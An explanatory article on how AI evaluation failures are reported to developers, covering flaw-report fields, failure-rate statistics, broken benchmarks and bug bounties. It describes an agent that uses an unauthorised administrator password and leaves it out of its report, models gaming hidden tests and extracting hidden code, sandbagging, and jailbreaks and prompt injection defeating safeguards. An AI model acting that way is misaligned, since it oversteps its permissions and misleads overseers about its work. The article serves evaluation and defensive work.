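# Reporting AI evaluation failures to developers, and what happens to the reports

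## What it means to report an evaluation result back to a developer

Reporting an evaluation result back to a developer, the organization that trains the model, means giving its staff enough evidence to see the failure for themselves, judge how serious it is and repair it. Developers of large AI models test them before release, as do outside academics, nonprofit laboratories, government institutes, hired specialists and curious users. When one of these outsiders finds that a model does something it should not, the developer is usually the only party that can change the model itself.

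Software security has for years had reporting channels, legal protections and payments for people who find flaws. General-purpose AI had few of these when researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere held a workshop on outside testing in October 2024, according to the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organization Humane Intelligence, told the workshop that flaws in AI are also harder to deal with than flaws in other software. AI systems are probabilistic, so the same input can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and tracing a harmful answer to its cause is difficult.

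### How developers make models, and how people test them

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In initial training, software runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves with users by training it further on good answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in ability to techniques that developers apply after initial training. Much of a model's caution also comes from post-training. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses post-training to make "helpful-only" models that answer any request, even a harmful one, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Developers also save checkpoints,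 which are copies of the model from particular points in training.

Developers put safeguards around the model: filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and rules for closing accounts. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers layer such protections across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, others remain. A user who gets a dangerous answer therefore cannot tell which layer failed.

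Model names can also mislead, because a complaint about "GPT-5" could concern any of several versions with different protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's tests and risks at release, compares the model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking was also the first of OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards for what the company classes as "High" cyber capability.

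An evaluation is a set of tasks or scenarios with a rule for scoring what the model does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and defines a transcript as the complete record of a trial, including messages, tool use, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the trial ends. For example, if an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) writes that it has booked a flight, the transcript contains that sentence, but only the database shows whether a reservation exists.

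Testers run the model through a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that connect it to the task. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the results. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model may finish a long job in a harness that preserves its progress and retries failed actions, but never complete it in a simpler one. The playbook also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a tenfold larger budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A report that a model failed therefore means that a particular version failed in a particular harness with a particular token budget.

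### One failure, from discovery to retest

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a small nonprofit asks an office agent to delete the old log files on a server and leave everything else alone. She has placed an administrator's password in a text file nearby. In 10 of 50 trials, the agent meets a permission error, opens the file, logs in as administrator and finishes the task. It mentions none of this in its closing message. Getting from this finding to a better model takes five steps (discovery, report, reproduction and ranking, repair, and retest), and the finding can be lost at any of them.

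A grader that checks only whether the log files are gone would pass all 50 trials. The researcher notices the password only because she reads the transcripts, and she may then decide not to report it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection and reporting channels. Terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can make an honest test look like a breach of contract.

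Even if she writes a report with the version, the harness, the transcripts and the rule that the agent broke, she still has to work out whom to send it to. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that a flaw in a model's API, the interface through which other companies build products on it, affects the developer and every company that uses the interface, and it is unclear whom a finder should tell. The office agent might be a small firm's product built on a large developer's model, and each company could assume that the problem was the other's. Rival models may well have the same weakness, but Longpre and Appel find that researchers often tell only one developer.

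An engineer at the developer now tries to reproduce the failure. If the true failure rate is one in five, the chance of seeing no failure in three trials is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so an engineer who stops at three is slightly more likely than not to see nothing and close the report. The chance of missing the failure falls to 11% with ten trials and about 1% with twenty. An engineer is more likely to make this mistake if the report leaves out the failure rate. The engineer can also miss the failure by using a different harness. If that harness doesn't let the agent open text files, for example, the agent will never read the password.

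Sometimes the test is wrong, and the developer is right to reject the report. Anthropic recounts that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result than the expected answer. Genuine failures go into a queue. Anthropic's engineers recommend ranking them by impact on users, so one that few users would encounter may stay in the queue for a long time.

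A developer can repair the failure by post-training the agent on examples in which it stops and asks, adding a monitor that blocks unexpected logins, or putting a plain instruction in the product. In each case the developer needs a test that the fix should pass, and the Anthropic post advises teams to turn reported failures into test cases. It also advises testing the cases where a behaviour should occur as well as those where it should not. An agent that learns to refuse every password will no longer misuse them, but it also can't help a customer who gives it one for a job.

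The last step is to run the test again. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and further testing before a developer decides on release. If the developer reruns only the original chore, a clean result may mean only that the agent no longer opens that one file. The researcher could try other chores and other hiding places, if she still has access and someone tells her about the repair. The task can then go into a regression suite, a set of tests that the model should pass nearly every time, so that the failure doesn't return unnoticed in a later version.

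### Four uses for the same finding

The researcher's 50 trials could also contribute to a published score, an audit and a notice to a government. People call all of these "reporting", but each has different readers with different needs.

| Purpose | Main readers | What the password finding must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | The developer's engineers | The ten failing transcripts, the exact version and harness, the steps that trigger the failure, how often it occurs |
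| Publishing a score | Researchers, customers, the press | All 50 trials, the scoring rule, the budget, the margin of error, the checks for faulty tests |
| Certifying fitness for release | Executives, insurers, regulators | The standard that the agent breached, whether the developer's monitoring catches the behaviour, how long the verdict holds |
| Notifying a government of an incident | A public authority | What happened outside the test, when, whom it harmed, what the developer did about it |

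An engineer can start work from one good transcript. A report that gives a score also needs to include the successes and the uncertainty. For example, 10 failures in 50 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of about 11% to 33%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The score also depends on what the scorer counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. The transcripts of those excluded successes are more useful to an engineer than either estimate.

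Certification covers much more than a single failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor would treat the password case as one piece of evidence about whether the company keeps its agents within their permissions. The auditor would also have to state the conditions under which the verdict holds and when it expires, since changes to a model or its software can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The proposal defines four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. When NPR reported on the field in the autumn of 2026, no law required outside evaluation, so developers still decided whether to release a model.

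A government notice is prompted by an event. Suppose a hospital's copy of the agent finds a stray password and wipes a live appointments database. The notice has to cover the harm and the response, and the researcher's trials help explain the cause and the risk of a repeat. Her finding alone would probably not qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "catastrophic" risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act, and a misused password on a test server is far less serious than either.

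### Who does the testing

An evaluator's independence from the developer affects both what it can find and what it can say. Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by the evaluator's contractual relationship to the developer. The developer's own staff do first-party evaluation, contractors do second-party evaluation, and people with no contractual relationship to the company do third-party evaluation. They acknowledge grey areas throughout.

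METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to classify (METR, 2026). METR described it as an independent external evaluation, and says that it controls its own research methods and takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But its staff worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post announcing the results. This contract makes the test a second-party evaluation by the definition above, although OpenAI uses "third party" for assessors who sign such agreements and to whom it offers pay. The contract is the better dividing line for judging whether bad results would reach the public, because it gives the developer a say over publication.

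Independent evaluation requires more than distance from the developer. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. An evaluator who writes test questions but cannot run them cannot check whether a repair worked.

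Companies have good reason to want outside testers, who find things that in-house teams miss. This is partly because outsiders may know a language, a branch of biology or criminals' habits that the in-house team doesn't. They also didn't write the tests that the model has already passed. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute built a custom harness to test GPT-5.5 and found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

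Outside evaluators mainly lack time and access. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators who have only these can see a failure but not the training data, internal monitoring or earlier checkpoints that might explain it.

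Developers have widened this access in stages. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased checkpoints since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023 after inviting specialists to probe it. But until recently, outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such late testing could not have caught the problem behind that summer's break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would work inside the company. It was paying the consulting firm for this work, though it said pooled or government funding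 would be better, as Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out. A month later, Anthropic extended employee-like access to METR, as it described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the evaluation, their staff may see checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers who did the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

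## What counts as a reportable failure

A failure is a departure from a stated expectation. The office agent that used a stray administrator's password was told to delete the old log files and leave everything else alone, so anyone who compares the instruction with the transcript can see that it failed. Without the instruction, the transcript would show an agent finishing its task in an odd way, and the researcher and the developer could argue indefinitely about whether it had done anything wrong. A failure report should therefore quote the expectation and describe the behaviour.

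*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, uses "flaw" for any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation in the real world. Safety engineers tend to call conditions that may lead to an incident "hazards", while security professionals tend to call them "vulnerabilities". The password finding is a flaw and a hazard, and it would become an incident if a hospital's copy of the agent wiped a live database. "Flaw" is slightly wider than "failure" because it covers implicit policies. Testers can remove this difference by writing down the implicit expectation, which also gives the developer something definite to dispute.

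### Whose expectation counts

The expectation that a model fails to meet can come from the developer's policy, its documentation, the law or the evaluator's own judgment. A developer will find it hardest to dismiss a breach of its own policy. But it can also narrow the policy's wording, so that some failures no longer count as breaches even though the model hasn't changed.

Documentation, such as a system card or the shorter model card that describes a model's uses and performance, contains factual claims that outsiders can test. It is useful only if the claims are definite. Outsiders can easily check a claim that a model refuses 95% of a certain kind of request, but would find it almost impossible to contradict a claim that it "handles sensitive topics with care".

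The law applies whatever the developer prefers, but it varies by place. Developers who advised Longpre and colleagues asked for the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law can also restrict what evidence a reporter may possess. Possessing child sexual abuse material may be a crime even for someone who wants to report a model for generating it, so the FLARE-AI form stops such reports and directs the reporter to specialist authorities.

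Where no rule yet covers a harm, the evaluator has to rely on judgment. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, may look trivial in one conversation but do serious damage across millions. An evaluator who reports it should state the standard the model failed to meet, for example that a model should not praise a business plan after identifying a fatal error in it. The developer may reject that standard. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw involves normative choices about acceptable behaviour, and that others may dispute theirs.

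### Three hard cases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has two entries about lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) ask whether such harms are the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem. For a rare bad output, the answer depends on whether the developer says to expect some failures or none. One invented case does not contradict a developer's statement that its model gets 2% of citations wrong, but one set of instructions for making a nerve agent does contradict a statement that the model never gives them. Even then, the developer needs to know how often this happens so that it can rank the report and test a repair.

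Behaviour that the developer intended is harder to classify. If a model refuses to discuss drug doses because its developer's policy requires it to, a nurse who finds the refusal harmful has a complaint about the policy. The complaint may be a good one, but it needs an argument about patients more than transcripts, and it should go to the people who write the policy. The refusal can count as a reportable failure if it breaks a law or contradicts a claim that the product suits hospitals.

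Features that each work as designed can also combine to produce a result the developer didn't intend. A sample report in FLARE-AI describes how someone recovered the final layer of weights (the adjustable numbers in a model) from OpenAI models. The company's interface let customers see and adjust the probabilities of possible next words, and using the two features together exposed those weights. The report cites an implicit expectation that the weights stay secret.

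A model can have a dangerous capability and still be working as designed. Suppose a tester switches off the safeguards and finds that a model can write a working attack on a common web server. The developer may need stronger safeguards as a result, but the model has not departed from any expectation. The capability counts as a failure if the developer had claimed that the model could not do this, or if a safeguard that should block the attack lets it through. The UK AI Security Institute found a failure of the second kind in GPT-5.5 when its attack got past the safeguards.

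Even an expectation about safeguards may not cover every case. McGregor and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which judges found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on the user's state of mind, and that refusing could be wrong if the user had a benign purpose. The judges also encountered content, such as certain depictions of religious figures, that is illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another.

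### The OLMo exercise of 2024

That exercise, held in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, was the first large public trial of judging reports against a model's documentation. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and answers. The organizers wrote a model card with deliberately ambitious claims and challenged participants to disprove them. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports, and the organizers paid $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund.

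Judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, assessed whether the problem in each report was significant, supported by the evidence, and in contradiction with the documentation. According to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner's account from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, one claim on the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer was consistent with that claim, so to meet the third criterion a hacker had to show that the model answered such questions more than 5% of the time.

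Many participants came from software security, where one working exploit is enough to prove that a system is vulnerable. The judges' most common reason for rejecting a report was that it showed a single example of a known weakness instead of a systematic failure. On the first day they introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. The small prize kept people interested, but it also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards. By the end of that day, the judges had stopped accepting single jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but he learned to demonstrate general failures and won $2,350.

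The prizewinner from CSET instead looked for a use that the model card seemed to permit but the model could not support. In one prompt, the user claimed to be a lawyer and asked for a summary of a nonexistent Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo supplied a bill number and described the bill's contents. The judges wanted more than the first eight prompts, so the winner wrote twelve more about other fictitious documents. The Allen Institute then added a warning about professional advice to the model card. The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants had not seen.

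McGregor and colleagues write that the warning substantially reduces the chance of similar harm among responsible users, but they did not measure this effect. A warning doesn't stop the model from inventing laws. The main weakness of judging reports only against documentation is that a developer can resolve a contradiction by changing the document instead of the model. McGregor and colleagues call this approach "denylisting", in which a developer permits every use except those it has found unsafe. The alternative is "allowlisting", in which the developer names the uses it supports and treats the rest as unsupported. Allowlisting gives testers a clearer target, but developers who advertise general-purpose models have little reason to publish a short list. McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine the two.

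An average can also hide a worse result for one group. The CSET account discusses whether a model that refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people needs a new model card. On a literal reading it does not, because the overall claim is still true. A tester who thinks the gap matters would have to appeal to some other expectation, such as equal treatment of different groups.

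The exercise also showed how easily people can misidentify the part that failed. WildGuard was supposed to trigger a guaranteed refusal when it detected a harmful request, but the organizers' setup only prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. The judges discovered this while reading reports, and the participants had no way to know. Many of their findings were therefore partly about how the two models were connected. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the runs in which the model behaved well. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

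Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reports that DEF CON's organizers called in February 2025 for a shared system for tracking AI flaws, modelled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue for ordinary software. The organizers also complained in their report that documentation of what models are supposed to do is "fragmented", as quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. Outsiders cannot show that a model has departed from its intended behaviour if nobody has written that behaviour down in one place.

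### What goes into a flaw report

A month later, researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions proposed a standard AI Flaw Report, legal protection for testers, and a center to route reports between companies. Shayne Longpre, one of the lead authors, had also worked on the OLMo paper. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who found flaws at the time either emailed a developer privately and heard nothing more or complained on social media. The standard form was meant to make flaws easier to reproduce and rank. The table describes the password case using the fields that Longpre and Appel list.

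| Field | Entry for the password case | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent, the version of the model beneath it, the harness and how the tester reached it | Rebuild the same setup and find the team responsible |
| Timestamps | The start and end of each of the 50 trials | Find the trials in its own logs and check which version was running |
| Description | The agent logs in with an administrator's password that nobody gave it | Spot duplicates and look for the same flaw in other products |
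| Steps to reproduce | The files on the server, the permission error and the exact instruction | Trigger the failure and turn it into a test case |
| Policy violated | The instruction to leave everything else alone, and any developer rule on permissions | Accept that this is a failure, or dispute the expectation |
| Tags for ranking | Security flaw, no harm so far, affects business customers | Compare its urgency with that of other reports |
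| Frequency | 10 failures in 50 trials, or 20%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33% | Decide how many reruns it needs, and compare later versions |

Timestamps matter because users of an online model often cannot see its exact version. If the developer changes the model on Tuesday, a failure from Monday may no longer occur, and an engineer without the date could conclude that the tester made it up.

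Longpre and colleagues later compared 12 existing forms and proposals, which ranged from 7 fields in OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd to 53 in one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Most had a field for the model's name but left other details of the system to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know how the finder accessed the model. A customer can use Anthropic's Claude through its website, its programming interface or another company's product, and the same prompt may cause a failure in only one of these.

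Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI compromises with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The required fields include the system, a description and the time, but the steps to reproduce, the policy violated and the frequency are optional. A tester can therefore submit a valid form that gives an engineer little to work with. The compromise may still be right if a longer form would have deterred the tester from reporting, but Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and ranking speed to future research.

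Their consultation suggested useful additions to the 2025 list. A session identifier lets the developer retrieve its own record of the conversation. Stating the desired behaviour alongside what the model did makes the expectation explicit. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, since a public flaw is more urgent, but only two of the existing forms included this question. Other fields call for information that an outsider usually doesn't have, such as whether a failure came from the training data, user feedback or the developer's hidden instructions. Any entry about the cause is therefore a guess and should be labelled as one.

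### Why chance matters

Language models vary their answers, so a failure has a rate, and a tester can only estimate it. Suppose a tester runs one prompt 200 times and gets a forbidden answer 6 times. The observed rate is 3%, but another 200 runs might give 3 failures or 10. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a rate near zero, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

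In this formula, p is the observed rate (0.03), n is the number of runs (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives an interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler textbook method puts an equal margin on each side of 3% and gives 0.6% to 5.4%. When a test finds no failures, the textbook method gives a margin of zero, which would suggest that the model never fails. The Wilson interval for 0 failures in 200 runs is 0% to 1.9%.

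An engineer at the developer is much more likely to miss a failure this rare than the password failure. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of at least one failure in 10 runs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, and she needs about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. But 3% is only an estimate, and she needs about 45 runs if the true rate is at the top of the interval and more than 200 if it is at the bottom. She can work out this range only if the report gives the counts, 6 in 200, as well as the rate.

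The same arithmetic can be used to test a claimed rate. According to the OLMo card, the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions, so it should answer at most 5%. If a tester asks 200 such questions and the model answers 15, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the interval runs from 4.6% to 12.0%, so the claim could still be true. If the model answers 20, the interval is 6.6% to 14.9%, which is good evidence against the claim.

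These calculations assume that every run has the same independent chance of failing, which may be wrong if the tester used several prompts. Suppose the 200 runs were 10 runs each of 20 prompts, and all 6 failures came from one prompt. The overall rate is still 3%, but that prompt failed 6 times out of 10, and an engineer who reruns it 10 times is almost certain to see the problem. If she reruns one of the others, she may never see it. Testers should give the rate for each prompt as well as the total.

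Selection can distort the failure rate too. If a tester tries 50 prompts and reports the one that failed most often, that prompt probably failed so often partly by chance, and its rate will tend to fall when someone else tries it. The tester can correct for this by running the prompt again and reporting only the new runs.

A failure can be serious even if it rarely occurs. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success, because an attacker can keep trying. A jailbreak that works 3% of the time takes about 33 attempts on average, so at ten cents an attempt, each success costs about $3.30.

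### When the test is at fault

Some apparent failures come from flaws in the test. Anthropic's flight-booking task, for example, marked Opus 4.5 wrong for finding a better answer. Two audits in 2026 showed how common this problem can be.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model receives a bug description and the unfixed code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 older problems and discarding the bad ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 problems from the set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

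In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

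These percentages apply only to problems that a strong model found difficult. The faulty ones make up about 82 of the full 500, or at least 16%. But difficult problems are the ones an outsider would report. Anyone who had sent those 138 to OpenAI as examples of bad programming would mostly have been reporting faulty tests. Three engineers had already approved each problem, so initial expert review was not enough to prevent these faults.

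OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training, and it recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and confirmed 200 as broken, while a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

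Broken tests can miss real failures as well as report false ones. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed broken ones amounting to at least a tenth of the whole set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped the test after finding that some models had passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

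METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 also fell because of exploited scoring, from about 13 hours to about 6. The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The model sometimes made intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted such runs as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

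When a model uses a loophole in a test to look for the answer instead of doing the work, the run can contain two findings, the loophole and the model's behaviour. The behaviour is a reportable failure if the instructions ruled out such shortcuts, or if the developer has stated that its model doesn't take them. The tester should report the two findings separately, because the test's author has to close the loophole and the developer has to fix the behaviour.

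Before attributing a failure to the model, a tester can take a precaution used in the SWE-Bench Pro audit. The engineers read the problem, the tests and the reference solution and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis or the model's attempt. This made them less likely to accept an existing explanation of the failure without first checking whether a correct answer could have passed.

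### Validity checks

A failure report should state which checks of this kind the tester made and what they found. OpenAI recommends that evaluators look for five problems:

- Reward hacking, in which the model gets credit through a shortcut. The tester should read successful transcripts as well as failed ones, and give the result with and without the suspect runs.
- Refusals, which can make a model look less able than it is. The report should give the number of runs that they affected.
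- Contamination, in which the model has seen the task or can look up the answer. New or private tasks reduce the risk.
- Broken problems, including ambiguous instructions, missing files, unreliable tools and wrong answer keys.
- Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it expects a good result to have unwelcome consequences.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but two of the checks it asks for, for reward hacking and contamination, often lower a developer's scores. It also asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the system and its safeguards, and the budget of tokens, time and attempts. For example, someone who reports that a safeguard failed should say how much effort the attack took.

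Sandbagging is the hardest of the five to rule out, because a model that hides an ability gives the same wrong answer as one that lacks it. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 by letting it know that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered every question correctly in both versions of a question-and-answer test. But its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognized a test of its alignment in 52% of the runs with this warning and in none of the comparison runs. Those signs are the main reason to doubt the scores, and a report that gave only the scores would have omitted them.

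## Public channels for reporting failures

A tester without a contract with the developer can report a failure through a feedback button, a form or email address, a vulnerability disclosure program, a bug bounty or a prize competition. These channels differ mainly in what they accept. Large developers pay thousands of dollars for a report of a flaw that lets an attacker steal a user's data. A report that a model gave someone a harmful answer usually belongs in a feedback form, which offers no payment and no promise of a reply.

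### From feedback buttons to prize competitions

A feedback button sends the developer a rating or comment from inside the product. Some developers also use these ratings in training. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google wants outsiders to report jailbreaks and alignment issues this way. Google also wants the reports to include the model, the context and other metadata, which a button inside the product can easily collect. But a comment box has little room for 50 transcripts and a failure rate, and a tester may never learn whether anyone read her comment.

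Forms leave more room for evidence. OpenAI has a form for reporting model behaviour, and tells people who find jailbreaks to use it so that its researchers can improve the model. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that even a detailed report would probably get no response, and suggested standard replies, such as one saying that someone else had already flagged the issue. One complaint doesn't show how often OpenAI replies, but testers who hear nothing can't tell whether their report was rejected or never read. Many companies offer only an email address. Longpre and Appel want an interface through which testers can report anonymously and stay in touch while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw.

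A vulnerability disclosure program is a standing invitation to report security flaws under published rules, with or without a reward. The developer's security staff read the reports. Under its *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, asks finders to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and offers them public credit. It can also list a flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, mainly if the flaw is in software it distributes. The policy excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other model behaviour, so these don't get a catalogue entry that other companies could look up.

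Bug bounties add payment, usually for the first person to report a flaw, and can pay more for better reports. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $30,000 for a complete report of a critical code-injection flaw and $3,000 for an incomplete one. According to Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, reviews typically take two weeks, and a finder who disagrees with the decision can ask for one re-review within 30 days. Microsoft may suspend people who submit many reports that no human has checked.

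A prize competition has a closing date and a fixed fund, and judges compare the entries with one another. An entry that reports a real failure can therefore win nothing if judges rank other entries higher.

### What four developers accept

OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty, in addition to its existing security bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) must apply and be accepted. Google launched a separate program for AI products in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It had set out its policy on publication a year earlier in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

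| Program | What it accepts | Top payment | What it excludes, and where that can go | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks, which go to the feedback form or to occasional private campaigns | Details after OpenAI authorizes it, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report |
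| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Security flaws, which go to a separate bounty | No jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak private information or extract a model's parameters | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, which go to in-product feedback | Anything, after giving Google reasonable notice |
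| Microsoft, Copilot Bounty | Security vulnerabilities in the consumer versions of Copilot | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Content issues, which go to the same portal under "AI derived harm" | A general description after the fix, and attack details 30 days later |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Google excludes prompt injection in itself but pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak data, so a tester should lead with the damage and present the wording that caused it as supporting evidence. OpenAI lists prompt injection as a separate category and pays if the attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful.

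OpenAI requires the hijack to work at least 50% of the time, but its announcement sets no minimum number of attempts. Seven successes in 10 give a 95% interval of about 40% to 89%, so the true rate could easily be below the threshold. With 15 successes in 20, the interval is 53% to 89%. The threshold saves engineers from chasing failures they can't reproduce, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attacker sends a malicious page to 1,000 people's agents and the attack works 20% of the time, it hijacks about 200 of them.

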